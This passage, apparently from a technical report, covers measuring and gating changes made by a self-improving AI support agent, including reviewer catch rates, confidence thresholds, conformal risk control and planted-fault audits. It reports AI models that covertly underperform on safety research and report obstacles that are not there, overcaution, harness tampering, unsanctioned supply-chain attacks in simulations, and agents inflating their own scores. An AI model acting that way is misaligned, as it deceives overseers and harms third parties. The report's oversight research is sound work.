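A fall in interventions can also mean weaker scrutiny. Suppose the agent makes 20 harmful changes in one month and the shop's reviewers catch 70% of them, rejecting 14. In a later month they reject only 7. The agent may now be making 10 harmful changes, with the reviewers still catching 70% and missing 3. Or it may still be making 20, with the reviewers catching only 35% and missing 13.

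The rising success rate supports the first explanation, but less than it appears to, because Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. A session with a fault that both the user and Claude overlooked would count as a success. Anthropic later reported a 76% success rate on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but it counted a session as successful only if the agent "clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without requiring corrections". Under this definition, the success rate would rise if users stopped correcting the agent, even if its work stayed the same.

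The behaviour of experienced users is somewhat reassuring. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, but notes that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. Users made 17% of them because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to go on alone.

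The fall in interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 is probably due in large part to better work by the agent, since the models also improved quickly on public benchmarks in this period. The count alone can't show whether scrutiny also weakened. An operator can check by tracking how often reviewers catch planted faults and how many harmful changes are discovered after approval. If interventions fall and neither measure worsens, the agent's work has probably improved.

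### How using AI affects reviewers' understanding

Reviewers can judge a change only if they understand the system it alters, and they may learn less about that system when AI does the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 52 software developers, most of them junior. All of them wrote two small features using Trio, a Python library new to them, and half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

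The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a large difference by the usual standards (0.74 standard deviations). The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic, where the research took place, suggests that the group without AI may have learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

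Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how developers used the assistant. Those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged less than 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. But each group had only two to seven members, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came directly after the task, so it doesn't measure how skills change over a year.

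Other trials had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the largest gains among those who asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. AI assistance evidently doesn't have to make reviewers worse, but habitually asking for the answer probably does. At the shop, a reviewer who has only approved the agent's tool code may be unable to repair it when it breaks, so the shop could have its reviewers write or fix some of that code themselves each month. Bodkin and colleagues go further and propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible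 for a piece of work understand it.

### AI help for reviewers

Human reviewers miss so much that it makes sense to add an AI reviewer. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can merge. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. Those bugs had reached users despite whatever checks were in place at the time.

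The analysis cannot show that the AI reviewer is better than a human one. It left out every bug that people had caught and looked only at those that got past the existing checks, so human reviewers would score close to zero on the same sample. It also doesn't report what share of harmless changes the AI reviewer wrongly flags. Without that figure, the reviewer can't be distinguished from a useless tool that catches every bug by flagging every change. The analysis also doesn't show that a busy engineer would have acted on the warnings. It covers only bugs that caused a recognised incident, so it leaves out harm that nobody has noticed.

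The result is also hard to apply to self-improving systems because people wrote much of the older code, while a model writes the support agent's changes. If the same model reviews those changes, it may miss faults for the same reasons it introduced them. Even if the one-third figure held for the 6 harmful changes that the shop's human reviewers miss, 4 would still take effect.

Other evidence on AI review is mixed. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said they would not have caught it themselves. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) tested a fully automatic process in which one AI wrote a fix for a software problem, an AI from another provider reviewed it, and the fix was then revised. In 40 completed runs on 12 problems, the review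 did not turn any failing solution into a passing one. The four solutions that passed the hidden tests at the end had already passed before the review. The benchmark is small and had no human reviewers for comparison, but it shows that adding a review step does not guarantee better results.

An AI reviewer can also change how the human reviews. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems. Each developer reviewed three programs under different conditions, including one with no help and one with a review by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4. Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems in both of these conditions, and the ChatGPT review did not save them time. ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42% of the problems on average, so the developers added very little. They kept 89% of the issues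 in the AI reviews and mostly looked at the lines those reviews pointed to. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for other evidence.

GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a better AI reviewer would raise the combined result. When the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted problem, participants usually kept all of them. But the bias would remain, and when the AI is more reliable, people have even less reason to look beyond what it flags. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous commands suggests that a person may then add little. The automatic check let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the human testers stopped only 6 of those. They caught about 5% of the commands that the automatic check missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so the two checks tended to fail on the same cases.

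Tufano and colleagues recommend using the automated review only after the manual one. For the shop's 50 high-consequence changes, the reviewer would record a verdict, then read the AI's comments and revise the verdict if needed. This order takes somewhat longer, because the reviewer can't use the AI's comments to skip ahead. Extra AI material adds review time in either order. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which reviewers spent 5.5% longer on each change when they could see AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, because they felt responsible for checking those too. The increase disappeared when Meta hid the fixes behind a click.

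## Setting confidence thresholds for changes that skip review

Reading the support agent's 950 ordinary changes would take 317 hours a month, and reviewers with a 70% catch rate would still miss about 5 of the 18 harmful ones. A confidence threshold saves most of those hours because reviewers read only the changes that score below it. In the illustrative figures, 650 ordinary changes score above the threshold, including 5 harmful ones, and 300 score below it, including 13 harmful ones. The threshold only works if the score separates harmful changes from harmless ones and keeps doing so as the agent rewrites itself.

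### Where the score comes from

The easiest confidence score to get is the agent's own estimate, such as a note that it is 95% sure its change is safe. This score is hardly independent of the agent's errors, because the misunderstanding that leads it to write a bad change also makes it confident in that change. An agent that has learned to value quick refunds will be just as sure about dropping the order-number check as about fixing a typo. The agent could also raise its scores by editing its own prompt.

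Agreement between repeated runs is a somewhat better measure of confidence. The operator asks the model for a verdict ten times and counts how often the answer is the same. Disagreement is a useful warning because it exposes guesses that a single confident statement would hide. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because all ten runs share the same training and blind spots. If they are all given the same misleading customer ratings, they will probably all approve the faster refunds.

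Instead, a separate model can score the change or the record of how the agent produced it. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple model on features of an agent's whole run. It beat the alternatives on eight benchmarks, both at matching confidence to results and at telling successes from failures. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates a coding agent's chance of success from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. Both methods rely on how the agent behaves rather than on its own stated confidence, so the signs of success they use may stop being reliable if the support agent adopts a new way of working. A judge that reads only the proposed change avoids this problem, but it may still make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both come from the same developer.

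Test results are the most independent source, provided the tests and everything they read are protected parts. For example, the score could be the share of 200 replayed customer conversations that the new version handles correctly. But if none of those conversations contains a fraudulent refund request, a change that approves such requests can still get a perfect score.

An operator can combine scores from several sources, but averaging them is risky because a high score can hide a low one. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes separate limits on performance, safety and added risk, all of which a change must meet. The system that proposes the change does not control the limits or the tests.

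### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgement is right. If 100 changes each have a well-calibrated 0.9 probability of being harmless, about 90 of them will be harmless.

A common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) calculates it by sorting an agent's predictions into ten groups by confidence. Each group has a gap between its average confidence and the share of predictions that proved right, and the error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

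expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group size ÷ total) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose the agent's average confidence is 0.97 for the 650 changes above the threshold and 0.80 for the 300 below it, while the shares that are actually harmless are 99.2% and 95.7%. With these two groups, the calibration error is 0.684 × 0.022 + 0.316 × 0.157, or about 0.065. The agent is underconfident, especially about the 300, but its score is still useful because harmful changes are much more common below the threshold. A score of 0.981 for every change would be almost perfectly calibrated, since 932 of the 950 are harmless, but useless for deciding which ones to read.

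Calibration therefore matters most when people treat the score as a probability. For choosing a threshold, two other quantities are more useful:

coverage = changes accepted unread ÷ all changes scored

selective risk = harmful changes accepted unread ÷ all changes accepted unread

The shop's coverage of its ordinary changes is 650 ÷ 950, or 68%. Its selective risk is 5 ÷ 650, or 0.77%, compared with 1.9% for all ordinary changes and 4.3% for the 300 that go to people. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too.

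### How well models judge themselves

Coding agents have been badly overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared agents' estimates of their chance of success with their success rates, which were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three overestimated their success, whether the estimate came before the work, after it, or from an adversarial review afterwards. In one example, the estimate rises from 72% before the agent has written any code to 78% partway through. Much stronger models have since replaced these three, so the size of the gap is out of date. An operator should repeat the comparison with its own agent before relying on anything the agent reports about itself.

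A related weakness is guessing. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions that they may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The lowest rates in the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each had a rate of 50% at maximum effort. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

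The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers were wrong. It also measures recall of facts, which is different from judging a change to a refund prompt. But the results show that a better model can be worse at declining to answer when it doesn't know. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%, yet Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions and Argon to about 2%. If the shop made a similar upgrade to its agent, it could not assume that the old threshold still worked.

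### Choosing a threshold from past changes

To choose a threshold, the shop needs past changes that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. It could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of recent ordinary changes, including ones that passed unread.
2. Have reviewers label each change without seeing its score.
3. Calculate coverage and selective risk at a range of thresholds.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps selective risk within a limit set in advance.
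5. Check the result on labelled changes that played no part in the choice.

The sample has to include changes that passed without review, because otherwise the team would have labels only for low-scoring changes. The threshold then has to be tested on changes that weren't used to choose it, because a threshold tends to look better on the set it was fitted to than on any other.

The table shows the options if the shop labelled all 950 ordinary changes from one month. The review hours and the final column include the 50 high-consequence changes, which a person always reviews. All figures are illustrative.

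| Threshold | Ordinary changes accepted unread | Harmful among them | Selective risk | Review hours | Harmful changes that take effect, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept none unread | 0 | 0 | None | 333 | 6.0 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 1 | 0.33% | 233 | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | 650 | 5 | 0.77% | 117 | 9.5 |
| 0.80 | 850 | 11 | 1.29% | 50 | 13.7 |
| Accept all unread | 950 | 18 | 1.89% | 17 | 18.6 |

At a threshold of 0.90, 5 harmful changes pass unread. Reviewers read the other 300 ordinary changes and miss 30% of the 13 harmful ones, or 3.9 on average. They also miss an average of 0.6 of the 2 harmful changes in the high-consequence class, which brings the total to 9.5. If the shop read 300 ordinary changes at random instead, it would spend the same 117 hours and let about 14.6 harmful changes through, so using the score stops about 5 more harmful changes a month.

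As the threshold rises, stopping each additional harmful change takes more review time. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 takes about 16 extra hours of review for every additional harmful change stopped, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes about 42. Whether 42 hours is too much depends on how much damage a typical harmful change does, which a confidence score does not measure.

One month of data also leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 5 harmful changes found among 650, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.25% to 1.8%, and the upper end is close to the rate for ordinary changes as a whole. Missing harmful changes during labelling makes the estimate too low. If labellers also catch only 70% of them, they will find 3.5 of the 5 on average, and the shop will estimate its selective risk at 0.54% when it is really 0.77%. Labelling therefore deserves more time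 per change than ordinary review, or at least a second reader.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee about the next case. The operator first defines a loss for each past change. Here the loss is 1 if the change is harmful and the threshold would have accepted it unread, and 0 otherwise. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) requires that the loss never increases as the threshold gets stricter. This loss meets the requirement, because a stricter threshold can only remove changes from the accepted group. The operator then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

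(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled past changes, k is the number of harmful ones that the threshold would have accepted, and α is the highest acceptable risk. The 1 added to k allows for the next change, which the formula treats as a harmful one that got through because nobody knows its outcome yet.

Suppose the shop sets α at 0.7%. At a threshold of 0.80, the formula gives 12 ÷ 951, or 1.26%, which is too high. At 0.90 it gives 6 ÷ 951, or 0.63%, so the shop would choose 0.90 from the thresholds in the table. The probability that the next ordinary change is harmful and passes unread is then at most 0.7%. A rate of 0.7% would mean between 6 and 7 such changes in a month of 950.

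The proof assumes that past and future changes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the 950 labelled changes and the next one are pooled, each of the 951 is equally likely to be the new one, so a threshold that keeps the average loss over all 951 at or below α also keeps the expected loss on the new change at or below α. The proof assumes nothing about the score, but with a poor score the method accepts very few changes.

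The guarantee holds only on average over both the labelled data and the next case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so an unlucky sample of labelled data can produce a threshold that lets through more than 0.7%. It also averages over all ordinary changes, so the risk could be close to zero for greetings and several percent for new skills. An operator who cares about the difference needs a separate threshold for each type.

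The guarantee also applies to the share of all changes that are harmful and pass unread, not to selective risk. With 68% coverage, a 0.7% limit on that share corresponds to a selective risk of roughly 1%. The basic method can't control selective risk directly, because selective risk sometimes rises as the threshold gets stricter. For example, if the highest-scoring change is harmful, a threshold that accepts only that change has a selective risk of 100%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) replaces each loss with the largest value it takes at any stricter threshold, which restores the guarantee but makes the chosen threshold stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can also hold for losses that sometimes rise at stricter thresholds if the method is stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one case makes little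 difference to the result.

A strict limit requires many labelled changes. Even if the threshold would have accepted no harmful changes in the sample, the formula still gives 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a limit of 0.7% needs at least 142 labelled changes and a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999. With fewer, the method sends every change to review.

### Why self-modification strains the guarantee

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may not be exchangeable. This is likely in a self-improving system, because every accepted change can alter the system that writes later ones.

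Scores can drift even if the agent doesn't intend it. Suppose the agent adopts an instruction to explain its changes more persuasively, and every score rises by 0.10 as a result. Changes that would have scored 0.80 or more now meet the 0.90 threshold, so 850 changes pass unread instead of 650, and 11 of them are harmful instead of 5. Review time falls from 117 hours to 50. To the shop's manager, the agent seems to have improved and to need less supervision.

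The mix of changes can shift even if the scoring stays the same. After a few months, the agent may have little left to improve in its wording and start changing tool code instead. A threshold based mostly on wording changes could then be badly wrong, and the shop would have few labelled code changes to test it on.

Harmful changes also accumulate if the shop does not find and remove them. At a steady 5 a month, 60 would pass unread in a year. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, no gate can keep its total risk finite over an endless run of changes while still accepting improvements without end. Under those conditions, either unsafe changes accumulate or the system stops improving. The result is about infinitely long runs, so it does not rule out a gate that works well for a year, but it is a good reason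 not to expect one fixed threshold to work indefinitely.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) instead limits how complex the system can become. It shows that a standard type of guarantee about learning from data still holds after self-modification only if there is a fixed bound on the complexity of everything the system could turn itself into. Its proposed gate therefore requires a minimum improvement on validation data and a cap on complexity. For the support agent, a limit on the number of active rules would be a crude version of that cap.

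### Testing each change against an error budget

An operator can rely less on past changes by testing each new version directly against the one in use, as Infinity Machine's gate does. This works even if the new version is unlike earlier ones, as long as the test tasks resemble the real work. Some bad changes will still pass by luck, and their number will grow as the gate tests more changes.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by spreading one error budget over the whole run. This sets a very strict standard, because it limits the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the system unacceptably worse. This share, which the paper calls the false evolution rate, is similar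 to selective risk.

Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, accumulates evidence for a new version like winnings from a series of bets. The evidence starts at 1, grows with each test task on which the new version does better than a tolerated minimum, and shrinks when it does worse. The gate accepts the change once the evidence reaches 1 divided by the error allowance for that round. With an error budget of 0.30 spread evenly over 30 rounds, the first allowance is 0.01, so the evidence has to reach 100. If the gate accepts that change, the next allowance is 0.02 and the threshold falls to 50, because one mistake is now a smaller share of the accepted total. A language model adjusts the allowances to favor promising changes, but the guarantee does not depend on how well it does this.

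Gao and colleagues tested the TRUST gate on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, with two models and five runs of each combination. They compared it with a greedy gate, which accepts any change that raises the validation score. On average, 45.6% of the changes that the greedy gate accepted were not real improvements, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. However, TRUST accepted only about 14% of the real improvements, compared with about 51% for the greedy gate. It still finished with a slightly larger average gain, 24.8 points against 23.6, because it rarely lost earlier gains. Of the two gates based on Wu and colleagues' approach, one accepted no changes and the other accepted three across all runs.

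These results suggest that a gate can be strict without slowing improvement much, but TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its performance in these tests. With the settings used, the guarantee is only that changes that lower the score by 10 points or more will make up, on average, at most 30% of those accepted. "Improvement" here also means only a higher benchmark score.

Reusing validation tasks is another weakness, because the system sees how its earlier changes scored on them and can come to fit those tasks without improving in general. TRUST corrects for this by requiring more evidence from reused tasks. Without the correction, 23% of the changes accepted for one model on one benchmark were not improvements. This fell to 10% with the default correction and to zero with a stronger one. Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the right strength from the data. An operator can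 reduce the problem by regularly adding tasks that the system has never been scored on.

### When to recalibrate

Recalibrating means labelling a new sample and choosing the threshold again. The shop could do this on a fixed schedule, say every month while the agent is new, and also whenever one of the following happens:

- The shop or its supplier replaces the underlying model or the model that produces the score.
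- Someone changes the tests or the way the score is calculated.
- The agent changes how it describes, justifies or rates its own changes.
- Coverage moves by more than 5 percentage points in a month (an illustrative limit) without a known cause.
- The mix of changes shifts noticeably, for example from wording to tool code.
- Staff find more harmful changes among the unread ones than the limit allows.

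A rise in coverage is the trigger people are most likely to ignore, because it saves them work. In the example of the drifting scores, the jump in coverage from 68% to 89% would be the only early sign of trouble.

Until the new threshold is ready, the shop should raise the old one or send all ordinary changes to reviewers. Labelling the minimum of 142 changes takes about 47 hours at 20 minutes each, although about 45 of those changes would normally have gone to reviewers anyway. The shop can't repeat this labelling after each of the hundreds of changes it accepts every month, so its threshold will always be somewhat out of date. Installing changes in weekly batches would help, since the agent that writes the changes would then stay the same for a week.

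### When a threshold is enough

A confidence threshold can replace human review of a change if a bad change would do little harm and could be undone, the shop has recent labelled data for that kind of change, and the system cannot influence the score. A new greeting can meet these conditions if it is stored in its own file and scored by protected tests. A refund rule needs review even if it scores highly, because the money may be gone before anyone notices a mistake. New tool code also needs review if nearly all the labelled data comes from changes to wording.

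The last condition is the hardest to meet, because most convenient scores use something the agent wrote. If the shop has nothing better than the agent's own confidence, it can use that to decide which changes people should read first, but not which they can skip.

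## Using adversarial probes to measure what the checks miss

The shop assumes in its calculations that reviewers catch 70% of the harmful changes they read. It can test this assumption with an adversarial probe, in which a tester plants known faults among the changes under review. If the tester plants 40 faults and the reviewers find 28, the measured catch rate is 70%.

### Probing the agent and probing its oversight

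The shop can probe the support agent or the people and programs that check it. It probes the agent by sending the new version hostile inputs, such as messages from invented customers demanding refunds they are not owed, and by rerunning a fixed set of safety tests after each batch of changes. It probes the oversight by submitting harmless imitations of bad changes and seeing whether they get stopped. The shop needs both kinds of probe because the agent may resist every hostile message while its reviewers approve changes unread, or may grant refunds to anyone who asks even though its reviewers are careful.

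Safety tests need repeating because a newer version of a model can be worse than the one before. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gives models simulated hacking exercises and records whether they attack parties outside the exercise. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did this more than OpenAI's earlier models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 0% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-6 Astra in 32%.

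An agent that refuses all 100 hostile refund requests in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If it receives 1,000 such requests a month, that would mean up to about 30 wrongful refunds.

### How to plant faults

The shop could run a planted-fault test in five steps:

1. Choose the fault classes. Good candidates are the kinds of change that would do the most harm, such as looser refund rules, wider access to customer data, tests that cover less than before and incomplete logs.
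2. Write each fault together with a harmless twin, which edits the same place for the same apparent purpose. If the fault drops the order-number check, the twin rewords the rule and keeps the check.
3. Hide both in ordinary work, with the same format and the same kind of explanation as the agent's real changes. Reviewers should know that the shop plants faults, but not when.
4. Score the reviews. The faults give the catch rate and the twins give the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless changes that a reviewer wrongly flags. A rejection counts as a catch only if the reviewer names the actual problem.
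5. Remove everything safely. The program that installs changes should refuse every planted item, even one that a reviewer has approved, using a list that neither the agent nor the reviewers can read. Staff then delete the items from the agent's memory and version archive, so that no later version builds on them.

The shop has to keep planted items out of the labelled data it uses to set its confidence threshold, because they would make harmful changes look more common than they are.

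The result depends on where the faults enter. Faults placed in the reviewers' queue test only the reviewers, so testing the whole chain, including the confidence threshold, requires submitting faults at the start of the acceptance gate. With a threshold of 0.90, the shop's checks stop an average of 10.5 of the 20 harmful changes, or about 53%, even though reviewers catch 70% of the harmful changes they read.

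### How much 28 out of 40 proves

If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. At the 0.90 threshold, the number of harmful changes that take effect each month could then be from about 8 to 12. Planting 160 faults would narrow the interval to about 62% to 77%, but at 20 minutes per item, the faults and their twins would take 107 hours to review, nearly as long as a month's normal reviewing.

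The total can also hide large differences between classes. The 28 catches might break down like this (illustrative figures):

| Fault class | Planted | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser refund rule | 10 | 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Wider access to customer data | 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| Test that covers less than before | 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| Incomplete log | 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |

Ten faults per class are too few to estimate catch rates precisely, but enough to show that these reviewers are much worse at spotting incomplete logs than loose refund rules. The overall 70% catch rate reflects the mix of faults the tester chose. If most of the agent's real harmful changes affected the logs, the reviewers' true catch rate would be closer to 30%.

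Planting too many faults at once distorts the measurement. Reviewers normally get 350 changes a month, of which 15 (4%) are harmful. Adding 40 faults and 40 twins raises the harmful share to 13%. Reviewers who keep finding faults are probably more alert than usual, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment seemed to be. Planting ten pairs a month would raise the share to only 7%, but the test would then take four months, and both the agent and the reviewers would change during that time.

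### Planted faults in real self-improving systems

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, applied this method on a large scale, with AI models as the auditors. By "harness tampering" they mean a change to the harness that makes a version look better without making it more capable, or that breaks a rule the harness should follow. They label each case by where it occurs and what it breaks. It can occur in any of five functions of the harness:

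- execution, which loads and runs a version
- evaluation, which turns its outputs into scores
- selection, which decides which versions to keep
- recording, which stores versions, results and decisions
- propagation, which passes versions, records or memory on to later rounds

The second label names one of seven obligations that the change violates:

- measurement validity: a measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it
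- representational fidelity: a record matches what happened
- procedural integrity: a calculation or decision follows the procedure that governs it
- authorization and access: actions stay within the permitted boundary
- protected artifacts: protected objects keep their required contents
- provenance: each item carries the correct source, version and run
- completeness: every required item is present when a decision depends on it

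For example, a stored score that differs from the one the harness computed is a failure of both recording and representational fidelity. The labels depend only on what the change altered, not on the model's intent or whether the change helped the model. A careless edit that loses half the test results therefore counts as tampering, as does deliberate falsification.

To build the test, Wang and colleagues took recorded changes from three self-improving systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the hyperagents and AFlow, which searches for better workflows. They had GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each change. In each pair, one edit violated a chosen obligation, while the other had the same location and apparent purpose but violated nothing. The researchers therefore knew the correct labels in advance, and an auditor could not score well just by recognising Sol's style, because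 Sol had written both edits. The final test had 1,765 cases in which the auditor judged lines that the researchers pointed out, and 1,801 in which it had to find the tampering itself.

| Auditor | Accuracy on lines pointed out | Catch rate when searching | False-alarm rate when searching | Cost of the search test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
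| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |
| fastText, a simple word-based classifier | 56.2% | 31.3% | 9.5% | Not given |

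Searching for faults is harder than judging lines that someone else has singled out, and closer to what a reviewer of self-generated changes has to do. Sol had the highest catch rate when searching, perhaps partly because it was looking for faults it had written, but Claude Opus 5, from another developer, came close. The trained version of Qwen had a catch rate of 83.4% but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless twins, which shows why the twins are needed to interpret a catch rate.

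Even the best auditors were much worse at explaining what was wrong than at flagging a problem. When searching, Luna found the tampering and named the right obligation in 46% of cases, and Sol did so in 61%. A person would still have to work out what many of the flags meant.

### Why most flags are false when faults are rare

Half of the planted edits in the test were bad, compared with 2% of the support agent's changes. This difference has a large effect on how far the shop can trust a flag. If b is the share of changes that are bad, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

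share of flags that are real = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose the shop runs Luna on all 1,000 monthly changes, with a catch rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. Luna flags 15 of the 20 harmful changes and about 59 of the 980 harmless ones, so only about one in five of its 74 flags is correct. If the shop automatically rejected every flagged change, it would lose about four harmless changes for each harmful one it stopped.

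The flags would still help decide what people read. A flagged change is ten times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and reading all 74 takes 25 hours. Reviewers who caught 70% of the 15 harmful ones would stop 10.5, as many as the 0.90 threshold stops with 117 hours of review. This comparison assumes that Luna does as well on the agent's real changes as on planted ones, and that people don't tend to miss the same faults. It also assumes that reviewers keep reading flagged changes carefully after learning that most flags are false.

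Lowering the false-alarm rate makes flags more trustworthy, but it usually means missing more harmful changes. A check with Gemini 3.7 Flash's rates would be right about roughly seven in ten of the changes it flagged, but it would miss 15 of the 20 harmful ones.

### Tampering findings in five systems

Wang and colleagues then ran Luna on the published records of five systems, including two not yet discussed in this report, ADAS and ScientistOne. ADAS designs agents by writing their code. ScientistOne is an automated research system that modifies the workspace it runs in but does not rewrite its own harness.

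| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These figures come from an imperfect model, so they don't measure how often the systems really tampered. One iteration can contain many edits, and each may set off a false alarm. If every clean edit had an independent 6.3% chance of being flagged, Luna would flag 18% of iterations with three clean edits and 73% of those with twenty. The true false-alarm rate is probably lower, because the 6.3% comes from twins that resemble tampering. Luna also misses about a quarter of planted faults. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of its output by hand. The findings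 are good evidence that these records contain many edits a person should look at, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

The kind of tampering varied with the system's design. In the hyperagents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. These presumably involve scoring code that the agents wrote for themselves, since the main experiments kept the benchmark tests out of the system's reach. Recording accounted for 30% of the findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine, execution for about 40% in both ADAS and ScientistOne, and provenance for nearly half in AFlow. An operator who planted faults only in the scoring code would learn little about the most common problems in some of these systems.

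In the two systems with long runs, the hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits that Luna flagged in the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Runs of 20 iterations or fewer accumulated very few findings, and some of AFlow's final agents had none. False alarms would persist in the same way, so the averages of 5.2 and 3.5 are no more certain than the percentages. But if even some of the findings are real, the early iterations deserve the closest checking.

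### Matched tasks and covertly weak work

A planted fault tests whether a reviewer can spot something bad in a change. It doesn't help when an agent does less than it could, because the work then contains nothing obviously wrong. A tester can detect this by giving the agent two matched tasks, which differ in only one respect, and comparing the results.

OpenAI used this method on GPT-6 Astra after its researchers noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings of November 2026, one researcher made no progress for days on a project about model sabotage until they switched to another model. OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making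 models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other.

Refusals explain little of this gap. The gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed the cases in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed those in which the model's written reasoning included a decision to secretly withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case with even a brief ethical doubt in the reasoning. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that never appear in the reasoning.

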